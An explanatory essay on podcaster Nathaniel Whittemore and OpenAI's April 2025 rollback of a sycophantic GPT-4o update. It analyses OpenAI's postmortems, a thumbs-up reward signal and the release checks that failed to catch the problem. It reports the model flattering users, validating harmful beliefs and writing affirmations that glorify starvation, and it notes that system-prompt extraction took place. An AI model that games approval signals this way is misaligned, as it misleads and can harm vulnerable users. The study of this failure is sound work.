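# Nathaniel Whittemore's coverage of the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

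## Whittemore's podcast and the April 2025 rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. People complained all weekend, and on Monday 28 April the company began a rollback, replacing the new version with an earlier one. It published a short explanation within days and a longer one on 2 May. Software companies roll back releases fairly often, usually because something breaks, but OpenAI rolled this one back because of how the model responded to users.

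Nathaniel Whittemore, known to listeners as NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast of AI news and analysis. He covers the industry broadly, but much of his work is for people who use AI in their jobs. They have to decide how far to rely on it, so a chatbot that praises every plan is a practical problem for them.

### The host and his show

Whittemore's podcast appears as *The AI Breakdown* in its episode notes for April 2024 and as *The AI Daily Brief* by August. Between 13 March and 16 April 2025, shortly before the rollback, he released thirty episodes in thirty-five days, most of them between fifteen and twenty-six minutes long. By the end of May 2026, the podcast's directory entry listed 991 episodes.

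A typical news episode opens with a few short headlines, then turns to one main subject. On 22 March 2025, Whittemore reported in the headlines that the chatbot Claude could now search the web, then spent the main part on six drastic moves that might rescue Apple's AI strategy. On 1 April, the headlines covered the stock-market debut of the computing company CoreWeave, and the main part covered the merger of Elon Musk's xAI with X. The split matters for anyone citing the show because Whittemore mostly reports events in the headlines and has room to argue in the main part.

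On weekends, Whittemore often reads out somebody else's essay and comments on it, a format he calls a long read. On Sunday 1 June 2025 he read Tim O'Reilly's "AI First Puts Humans First" and added his own view that efficiency alone is too small a goal and the larger opportunity in AI is in new things people could do. A week later he presented Thomas Ptacek's "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts" under the title "Why AI Skeptics Are Nuts". Telling the essayist's opinion from Whittemore's in these episodes takes some care. He also does interviews, including one of about an hour with the music producer Rick Rubin on 23 May 2025.

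No published audience figures show who listens to the podcast, but its subjects and advertisers suggest managers and professionals. In March 2025 Whittemore argued that "AGI", the industry's term for AI with general human-level ability, is a distraction for businesses. In June he told companies to move faster on AI because, he said, the winners of the next decade would emerge within one or two years. The show's own description is broader and includes creativity, jobs, "alignment" (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the risk that AI might end humanity.

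Whittemore also sells services to the companies he addresses. In April 2024 the podcast's notes advertised his company Superintelligent as newly launched, with more than 300 video tutorials on using AI. By March 2025 it offered an "Agent Readiness Audit", which scores how prepared a firm is to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. His sponsors that spring included the consulting firm KPMG and Vanta, which sells compliance software. Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT, was listed as a sponsor in June 2025 and again in The AI Daily Brief's notes that December.

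The sponsors of Whittemore's podcast, *The AI Daily Brief*, sometimes overlap with its subject matter. The main subject on 28 June 2025 was a KPMG survey of over 130 executives, which found that full deployments of AI agents had tripled in a quarter. In early 2026 Whittemore labelled his recap of February as sponsored by KPMG. He is open about these arrangements. Still, his company Superintelligent earns money when businesses adopt AI, which gives him a reason to treat a fault like flattery as a problem to manage rather than a reason to avoid AI. Google's sponsorship creates a different incentive, since a failure at ChatGPT benefits Gemini. Neither interest shows that any particular judgement of his is wrong, but both are relevant to assessing his views on OpenAI.

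### Sycophancy, and how a model can learn it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some users call it "glazing". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it to include agreeing with a user's view even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. Georgetown Law's July 2025 *Tech Brief* on the subject focuses more on the cause, describing models that pursue human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who grade their answers, without improving the answers. Friendliness alone doesn't meet either definition, so a warm reply that corrects a user's arithmetic isn't sycophantic. A curt reply is sycophantic if it leaves the error uncorrected because the user seems attached to it.

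The grading happens during training. A language model first learns from large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. Post-training comes next and shapes the length, caution and tone of the model's answers. In one common method, the model repeatedly produces answers, and each answer is given a score, called a reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

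Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers score answers with stand-ins. These include the preferences of paid graders, checks against written rules, and thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and one answer lists the flaws while another praises the user's courage. The first answer would save the user money, but if the second gets more thumbs-up, a reward signal built on those ratings will push the model towards praise, even if no one intends it.

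OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company uses it when shaping ChatGPT's default personality, the tone and manner ChatGPT has unless the user chooses another. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the April update was meant to improve this default personality so that the model would feel "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks".

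Before a release, a developer can catch a bad result in two main ways. An offline evaluation tests the model without live users, for example on a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of the others. The two methods can give conflicting results, and an A/B test is poor at catching flattery, since people may well come back more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

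### What ChatGPT told people

One user pretended to have an eating disorder, told ChatGPT that they welcomed the hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations praising those feelings. ChatGPT provided them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Bloomberg reported the exchange, and DeepLearning.AI repeated it in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Because the user was acting, the exchange is evidence of what the model would write and not of harm to anyone, though a person who really was starving could have typed the same words.

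Other reports concerned people who may not have been acting. *The dangers of sycophancy*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, mentioned examples of the model egging on users who appeared to be having psychotic episodes and encouraging someone to emotionally abuse a partner. The newsletter's general complaint was that the model did not push back at all.

"Flattery" is a rather mild word for this, and OpenAI came to agree. In its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It linked this behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance on the chatbot.

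Transformer noted with concern, however, that many users seemed to like the sycophancy. This complicates any account in which users simply rejected a bad product. The people who posted screenshots and complained were self-selected, and someone who felt encouraged by ChatGPT that weekend had little reason to post.

### From release to second postmortem

The update went out on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend people shared examples of its stranger replies, and on Sunday 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in a post. The newsletter AI For Humans quoted him as saying that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He added that some parts of it were very good, and promised fixes "asap", some that day and some during the week.

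Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, likewise attributed the change to a series of updates. OpenAI's later explanations focus on the single release of 25 April. Both accounts can be true if an earlier update had already made the model more sycophantic and the 25 April release made it much more so. So a mid-April complaint about ChatGPT's flattery isn't necessarily misdated.

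OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April. By Wednesday it said that it had rolled the update back and that people were using an earlier version. Goldman (2025) reported the reversal on 1 May in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The April update had lasted about five days at most.

By 30 April, OpenAI had published its first postmortem, an explanation of what had gone wrong, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, called the post relatively thin (Willison, 2025). He thought it more notable that OpenAI had put one on its news site at all, and took that as a sign of how big the story had become, since several journalists had already contacted him about it.

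The second postmortem followed on Friday 2 May, one week after the release. It explained the causes in more detail, including one that Willison highlighted: an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In between, OpenAI staff had been giving much the same account less formally. Ethan Mollick, a professor whose blog One Useful Thing has supplied several of Whittemore's weekend readings, wrote in *Personality and Persuasion* that OpenAI had said in public, in chats on Reddit and in private conversations that the extra sycophancy was a mistake and not an attempt to manipulate anyone's feelings. Mollick was more struck by the users, who reacted to what the company had regarded as a minor update to "their" AI as if a friend had started acting strangely.

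The number of people using ChatGPT helps explain why all this happened so quickly. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used it each week. At that scale, a fault that most users never notice can still be serious. If, hypothetically, only one in ten thousand users had received a dangerous reply, that would have been 50,000 people in a week. OpenAI did not publish an actual count.

### The show before and after the affair

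It is unclear which of Whittemore's episodes between 26 April and mid-May 2025 covered the rollback, and whether he treated it as a headline item or a main subject. The episodes below are from outside those weeks and are not about the rollback, but each touches on a question it raised.

| Date | Episode | Where it touches the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2024 | "Debating GPT-4 Reduced Conspiracy Theories" | A chatbot that argues against its users' beliefs |
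| 8 April 2025 | "How Big a Deal is Llama 4's 10M Token Context Window?" | Strong test scores, disappointed users |
| 28 May 2025 | "What to Use Claude 4 For" | Choosing a model by the job and not by general benchmarks |
| 19 June 2025 | "20+ New Jobs that AI Will Create" | "AI personality directors" as a future occupation |
| Early 2026 | "The Big Questions That Will Decide the Consumer AI War" | "Vibes" against performance in the choice of a chatbot |
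| 29 May 2026 | "Claude Opus 4.8 First Impressions" | Early users' reports of less bluffing and more pushing back |

The 2024 episode is the closest in subject, though it concerns the opposite behaviour. It covered a study from MIT and Cornell in which people who believed a conspiracy theory debated it with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 gave each person counter-evidence tailored to what they had written. Their confidence in the theory fell by 20%, and the effect lasted for months. The AI Daily Brief's notes for the episode describe the result as hopeful but also call for responsible use, because a model that can talk people out of a false belief has considerable persuasive power.

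The Llama 4 episode came out seventeen days before the April update. In his description of the episode, Whittemore noted that Meta's new models had scored well on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but that many users found them underwhelming in practice. The show had therefore already discussed the gap between developers' measurements and users' experience when GPT-4o began flattering its users.

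## How OpenAI explained the failure

OpenAI's account of the April update shows a similar gap between measurements and experience. Before the release, most of the company's numbers favoured the new version, but some of its expert testers thought it felt wrong. OpenAI relied on the numbers and released it. The second of its two postmortems explains much more than the first, so most of what follows comes from the second.

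### Combining reward signals

OpenAI calls its regular changes to ChatGPT's models "mainline updates". Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major ones for GPT-4o, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into a single model, and evaluate it for launch.

OpenAI's post-training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's own answers using several reward signals. The signals it lists include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The company also has to decide how much each signal counts.

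The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

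OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost. The following example is purely illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs data, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs data has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- Frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
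- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which means once *w* passes about 0.29.

| Weight on thumbs data | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattering |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.78 | Flattering |

The primary signal gives the frank answer the higher score in every row. It just counts for less and less.

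With the same numbers, two changes can each look harmless alone but fail together. Suppose an update adds two signals, each with a weight of 0.2, and both score these answers the way thumbs data does. In a test of either signal alone, the frank answer would score higher, 0.72 to 0.66. With both signals, the combined weight is 0.4, and the flattering answer would score higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI has not said that the April update contained a second signal like this, and the changes to memory and data may have worked differently.

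Real training uses many prompts, and the model can discover new kinds of high-scoring answers along the way. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Such a predictor only approximates what users think, so GPT-4o could have learned to raise the predicted rating without giving better answers. Lambert thought this reward was probably too easy to exploit. This account is an informed guess, but it fits what OpenAI disclosed.

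### How much thumbs data and memory explain

A weakness of thumbs data is that the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in whether it is any good, unlike a paid grader. In a comment that Lambert quoted, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that sycophancy probably results from having people rate answers to their own questions.

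Later research suggests that the general bias toward validating answers is fairly small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. People preferred the more validating answer more often, but only by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. However, in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin reached 23.4 points when a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The study didn't use ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it can't show what happened in April, but it makes OpenAI's claim that several changes acted together more plausible than the idea that users simply voted for flattery.

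OpenAI was more tentative about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. This may partly be because memory is hard to test. As Lambert pointed out, a developer would need to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic user profiles and found that placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is evidence that personal context can increase sycophancy in general, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's memory did so in April 2025.

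### The system prompt as a proposed cause

Before either postmortem appeared, people outside OpenAI had a simpler explanation, which was that the system prompt was to blame. A system prompt is the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, posted that the company had launched the update with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix.

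A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the system prompt before and after the change, and Willison (2025) published the two versions side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, it told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

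On 30 April, Willison wrote that he had decided to believe this explanation because OpenAI had not denied it. He later added a correction, noting that OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that other observers had reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The correction fits OpenAI's second postmortem, which described the new prompt as a quick measure introduced late on the Sunday night to reduce the harm while the company prepared the rollback.

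McLaughlin's statement is still hard to explain, because he worked at OpenAI and blamed the system message. The newly trained model may have reacted more strongly to an old instruction than earlier versions had, but OpenAI has not said so. If the prompt alone had been at fault, changing it would have been enough, but OpenAI went on to replace the model.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that instructions could solve the problem. He told Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The new prompt could have removed the most embarrassing praise without removing subtler agreement.

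### Why the release checks did not stop the update

OpenAI had several chances to catch the flawed training run before it reached the public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The winning version was called HH internally.

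OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the company's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

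At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend time talking to each new version, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off. The version was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion did not count as a formal finding of the hands-on testing. But if the employees are right, "slightly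 off" understates what the testers had told their colleagues.

Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they tested mainly for direct harm by a malicious user, not sycophancy. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI tested for hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception as well, but mostly to track progress. Only frontier models and risky new products went through further checks, including red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI reported no failed safety test for the April update. A model that encourages an ordinary user's bad decision can pass tests for malicious use.

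The A/B test came last, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also looked at thumbs ratings at this stage, which made the test a weak check on the new reward signal. The training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test treated a thumbs-up as a sign of success, so if flattery inflated the ratings, it affected both.

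OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that a lab looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that slightly odd models are common. Researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they can easily discount an unexplained feeling that something is off. This makes the decision to release understandable, but it also means the testers had little chance of changing it. Vibe checks are meant to find faults that don't show up in the numbers, yet OpenAI treated the lack of supporting numbers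 as a reason to go ahead.

The public had little warning either. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The company later admitted that it had included too little in the notes and explained that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

### What OpenAI promised to change

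In the second postmortem, OpenAI committed itself to the following changes:

- **Launch decisions:** It would formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even on qualitative evidence and with good A/B results.
- **Testers' judgement:** Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
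- **Sycophancy tests:** Evaluations for sycophancy would become part of the release process, alongside better offline evaluations and A/B tests in general.
- **The Model Spec:** It would work on better ways to test whether models follow its published principles.
- **Alpha testing:** In some cases, users could opt in to try a version before launch and give direct feedback.
- **Communication:** It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

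The commitment on launch decisions is probably the most important, because it directly addresses the choice OpenAI got wrong. Outsiders can also occasionally observe it. In September 2026, the company cancelled a model that had got worse on deception and on asking users for permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which cited a Wall Street Journal story.

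OpenAI had made different promises in its first postmortem. It said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before deployment, and expand its evaluations. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. Users would get more control, including a choice of several default personalities, and OpenAI was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

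### Comparing the two postmortems

Apart from the remark about short-term feedback, OpenAI's first postmortem largely explained the failure as a problem of default personality, since no single default could suit every user. It did not mention the release checks or the concerns testers had raised. In the second, OpenAI named the new reward signal, described the checks and admitted that it had made a bad decision. The second postmortem did not mention the choice of personalities or the plan to weight long-term satisfaction.

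The two postmortems are also hard to reconcile on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, OpenAI mentioned the ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, as if this were routine. In the second, it described them as an additional reward signal introduced in the April update. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. The company may have used them less directly before, but it did not explain.

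The rollback also did not return users to a model free of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March and one of the updates Altman had complained about. OpenAI wrote that the restored version had "more balanced" responses, but a version could be more balanced than HH, the update it replaced, and still be sycophantic.

Willison had found the first postmortem thin but was delighted with the second. He compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage, except that the incident was a bug in an AI's personality. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the disclosure but was much harsher about its contents. He was astonished that worrying behaviour had not already been enough to block a launch, and he would let the expert testers veto one unless someone could persuade them to change their minds.

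Adler's criticism began with OpenAI's own rules. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In the version of the Model Spec dated 11 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which called for a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule because it leaves out that the lines don't follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern, so praise for a dangerous plan clearly breaks it too.

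After the second postmortem, Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy, and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. A few days later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asked what such tests would have shown and whether the problem had gone away. Readers can't answer either question from the postmortems, because OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the April update or for the version that replaced it. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that the company still had not published technical details of its fixes.

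Some people suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed the change only when users objected. Lambert had heard this from well-respected people in the field but disagreed. He blamed an error in training and evaluation, and wrote that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs weren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries complicate this a little, because they found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for its product team. OpenAI could have released a sycophantic model without anyone wanting one, if the staff who trained it added a signal that rewarded agreement and the staff who released it valued a measure that flattery improves.

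OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. Mowshowitz considered this the main omission and thought the company should use such ratings only to assess models. Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI employee, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI said that the signal is often useful and that it had failed to interpret user feedback correctly. In the worked example, its critics wanted *w* to be zero, while OpenAI left open using a smaller *w* with better tests.

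## What Whittemore concluded about personality, feedback and releases

Whittemore's comments on the April update at the time have not been found, and his episodes about other things should not be read as a verdict on OpenAI. But over the following year he covered some of the same questions: who designs a chatbot's personality, whether models disagree with their users, and how to judge a new release. Most of the evidence comes from episode descriptions a few sentences long, which give his positions but little of his reasoning.

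### Who should set a model's personality

On 19 June 2025, about seven weeks after the rollback, Whittemore listed more than twenty jobs that AI might create, including an "AI personality director" who would craft how a brand interacts with people through AI. On this view, personality matters enough to need a specialist, who works for the company that deploys the chatbot. In his description of the episode, he mentions neither sycophancy nor any role for users.

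Meta was already doing something like this. In Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*, Casey Newton reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta engineer, had shared part of the system prompt for the company's chatbot. Meta instructed the chatbot to avoid being a neutral assistant unless directly asked, and to show a personality that was "edgy over prudish". A spokesperson told Newton that the aim was to make the chatbot enjoyable and interesting, not to drive engagement. Newton doubted that there was a difference. Customers who enjoy a chatbot's company are more likely to come back, so a personality director at a bank or a shop would have the same trouble separating the two. Hiring one therefore wouldn't settle whose interests the personality serves.

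In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users revolted. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user called the change a bait-and-switch. The user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". That Sunday, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He seemed a bit surprised by how attached some people were to particular models.

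The post's ten thousand upvotes equal about one for every 50,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in the spring, so they are evidence of how strongly some people felt, not how many felt that way. Still, the protest was enough to make OpenAI reverse a major product decision within days, which supports treating personality as important. It fits less well with leaving the choice to the company alone, because the people who objected had built habits around a manner that OpenAI could change overnight, and some relied on it for emotional support.

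The post also doesn't show whether GPT-4o had been good for the author. A warm model might have given sound advice kindly or agreed with everything.

OpenAI later retired GPT-4o anyway, and it has since offered personality settings, as it promised in its first postmortem. The settings only partly address the August protests, because they let people adjust the tone of OpenAI's current models but don't bring back a particular model someone misses. The developer also still has the harder decision of how honest a warm personality should be. A user who picks one probably hasn't asked to hear that a bad business plan is good. It seems reasonable to let users choose the warmth and to hold every setting to the same standard of honesty.

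In May 2026 Whittemore discussed why a model's harness, the software and instructions around it, may matter as much as the model itself. His subject was Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.8 and its coding tools. Extending the point to personality would be risky, since a new system prompt had not been enough to fix GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Approval and disagreement

None of these episode descriptions mentions thumbs data or training on users' approval. Whittemore came closest to the subject in that same episode on Opus 4.8, released on 29 May 2026. In its description, he called the model a "modest but meaningful upgrade" and said early users had noticed better judgment, less bluffing, stronger self-checking and a greater willingness to push back. These were other people's findings, which he introduced in the transcript, *First Impressions of the New Opus 4.8*, as "everyone's first impressions".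 A summary published with the transcript added that the model asked the right questions and caught its own mistakes when writing code.

Users praised a model for disagreeing with them, even though many had seemed to enjoy the flattery a year earlier. The kind of work probably explains some of the difference. A programmer who is told that broken code works will find out when it fails, so the harm from flattery is obvious. Two days later, Whittemore explained a command called /goal, which sets a coding agent a longer task. He stressed that the agent needs a clear finish line and evidence that it has finished, and he recommended the method for audits, research and vendor reviews too. Such evidence makes it harder for a pleasing answer to pass as a good one, but many requests to a chatbot have no clear finish line. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, for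 example, may never learn that the answer was bad.

Newton thought that a company that believes it is fighting for survival in AI will be tempted to exploit people's preference for hearing what they want to hear. His main example was Meta, but the argument applies to any company that measures success by whether users return, as OpenAI's product team did by April 2025.

The rollback counts against the simplest version of this argument, because OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well with users in its own A/B test. But OpenAI acted after a weekend of public ridicule, and the temptation Newton described is strongest when nobody is complaining. The reception of Opus 4.8 is a better reason for optimism, since it suggests that some customers will choose a model partly because it pushes back. However, these were early impressions from enthusiasts who tried the new model immediately, and they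 are little evidence of what people who want company from a chatbot would choose.

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Willison noted these higher rates when he quoted the study on 3 May, so the figures predate Opus 4.8, and the newer model may do better.

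The rates may be high because Claude has little to check the user's claims against. In a conversation about a relationship it normally gets only one side of the story, and in one about spirituality there may be no agreed standard of accuracy. The pattern also fits what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena.

The study measured how often Claude was sycophantic, not why, so it can't show that training on approval is to blame. But it casts doubt on whether removing thumbs data would be enough. Anthropic has its own training methods and had been testing for sycophancy for years, yet it still found the problem in Claude. In May 2025 Goldman reported that experts saw no easy fix, and a year later that still looked right.

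### Testing and explaining releases

Whittemore's clearest advice about new models was for customers, not labs. On 28 May 2025, a month after the rollback, he argued that the key is to work out which specific job a new model suits, instead of comparing general benchmarks. The April update is a good example, because OpenAI's general tests looked fine but the fault appeared when people asked for an opinion on their own ideas.

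The advice assumes that customers know when they have a new model, but Newton described that spring's updates to GPT-4o as "invisible". If a firm had tested ChatGPT in March on reviewing its staff's proposals and liked the results, those results would have been out of date by the last weekend of April, even though the firm had changed nothing.

After the August protests, Altman said that ChatGPT would show which model was answering each query. This helps when GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, but it would not have helped in April, because the flattering version and its replacement were both called GPT-4o. Customers would also have needed a version number or date and a note on what had changed.

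Two of Whittemore's episodes from June 2025 touch on who should check AI models. His list of future jobs included AI auditors, who would ensure that models are transparent. His report from the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference, named evaluations ("evals") among the event's top themes. Neither was a recommendation to OpenAI, but an outside auditor would still have added an independent review, which OpenAI's checks on the April update lacked.

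A single sycophancy score could also mislead auditors. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Suppose, as an invented figure, that relationships account for 15% of guidance conversations. If a new version raised the relationship rate to 35% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise only to 10.5%. A release team might dismiss that as noise, even though the model had become much worse for people asking about their relationships. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and those tests would be more useful if they scored sensitive subjects separately.

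In an episode of 24 May 2026, Whittemore also drew on Dan Shipper's essay "After Automation" to argue that automation is creating more work for human experts. The essay and the episode were about agents in the workplace, but the idea can also be tested against OpenAI's release process. Having expert testers in that process achieved little in April 2025, because they lacked the authority to stop the release.

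For customers, the reports Whittemore collected on Opus 4.8 serve some of the same purpose as a vibe check. In its announcement, Anthropic called the model "a more effective collaborator" and published a table comparing it with other models on coding, reasoning and practical office tasks. Whittemore's episode added users' accounts of how the model behaved when it disagreed or was unsure. Such reports can help a manager decide whether to switch, but they are available only after people have started using the model.

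OpenAI ended up relying on late reports of this kind twice in 2025, in April and August. It reversed course quickly both times, and may have been right to. But a lab that simply follows its loudest users is still responding to short-term feedback. Keeping the old model available for a while after each release would have given OpenAI time to find out what other users thought.
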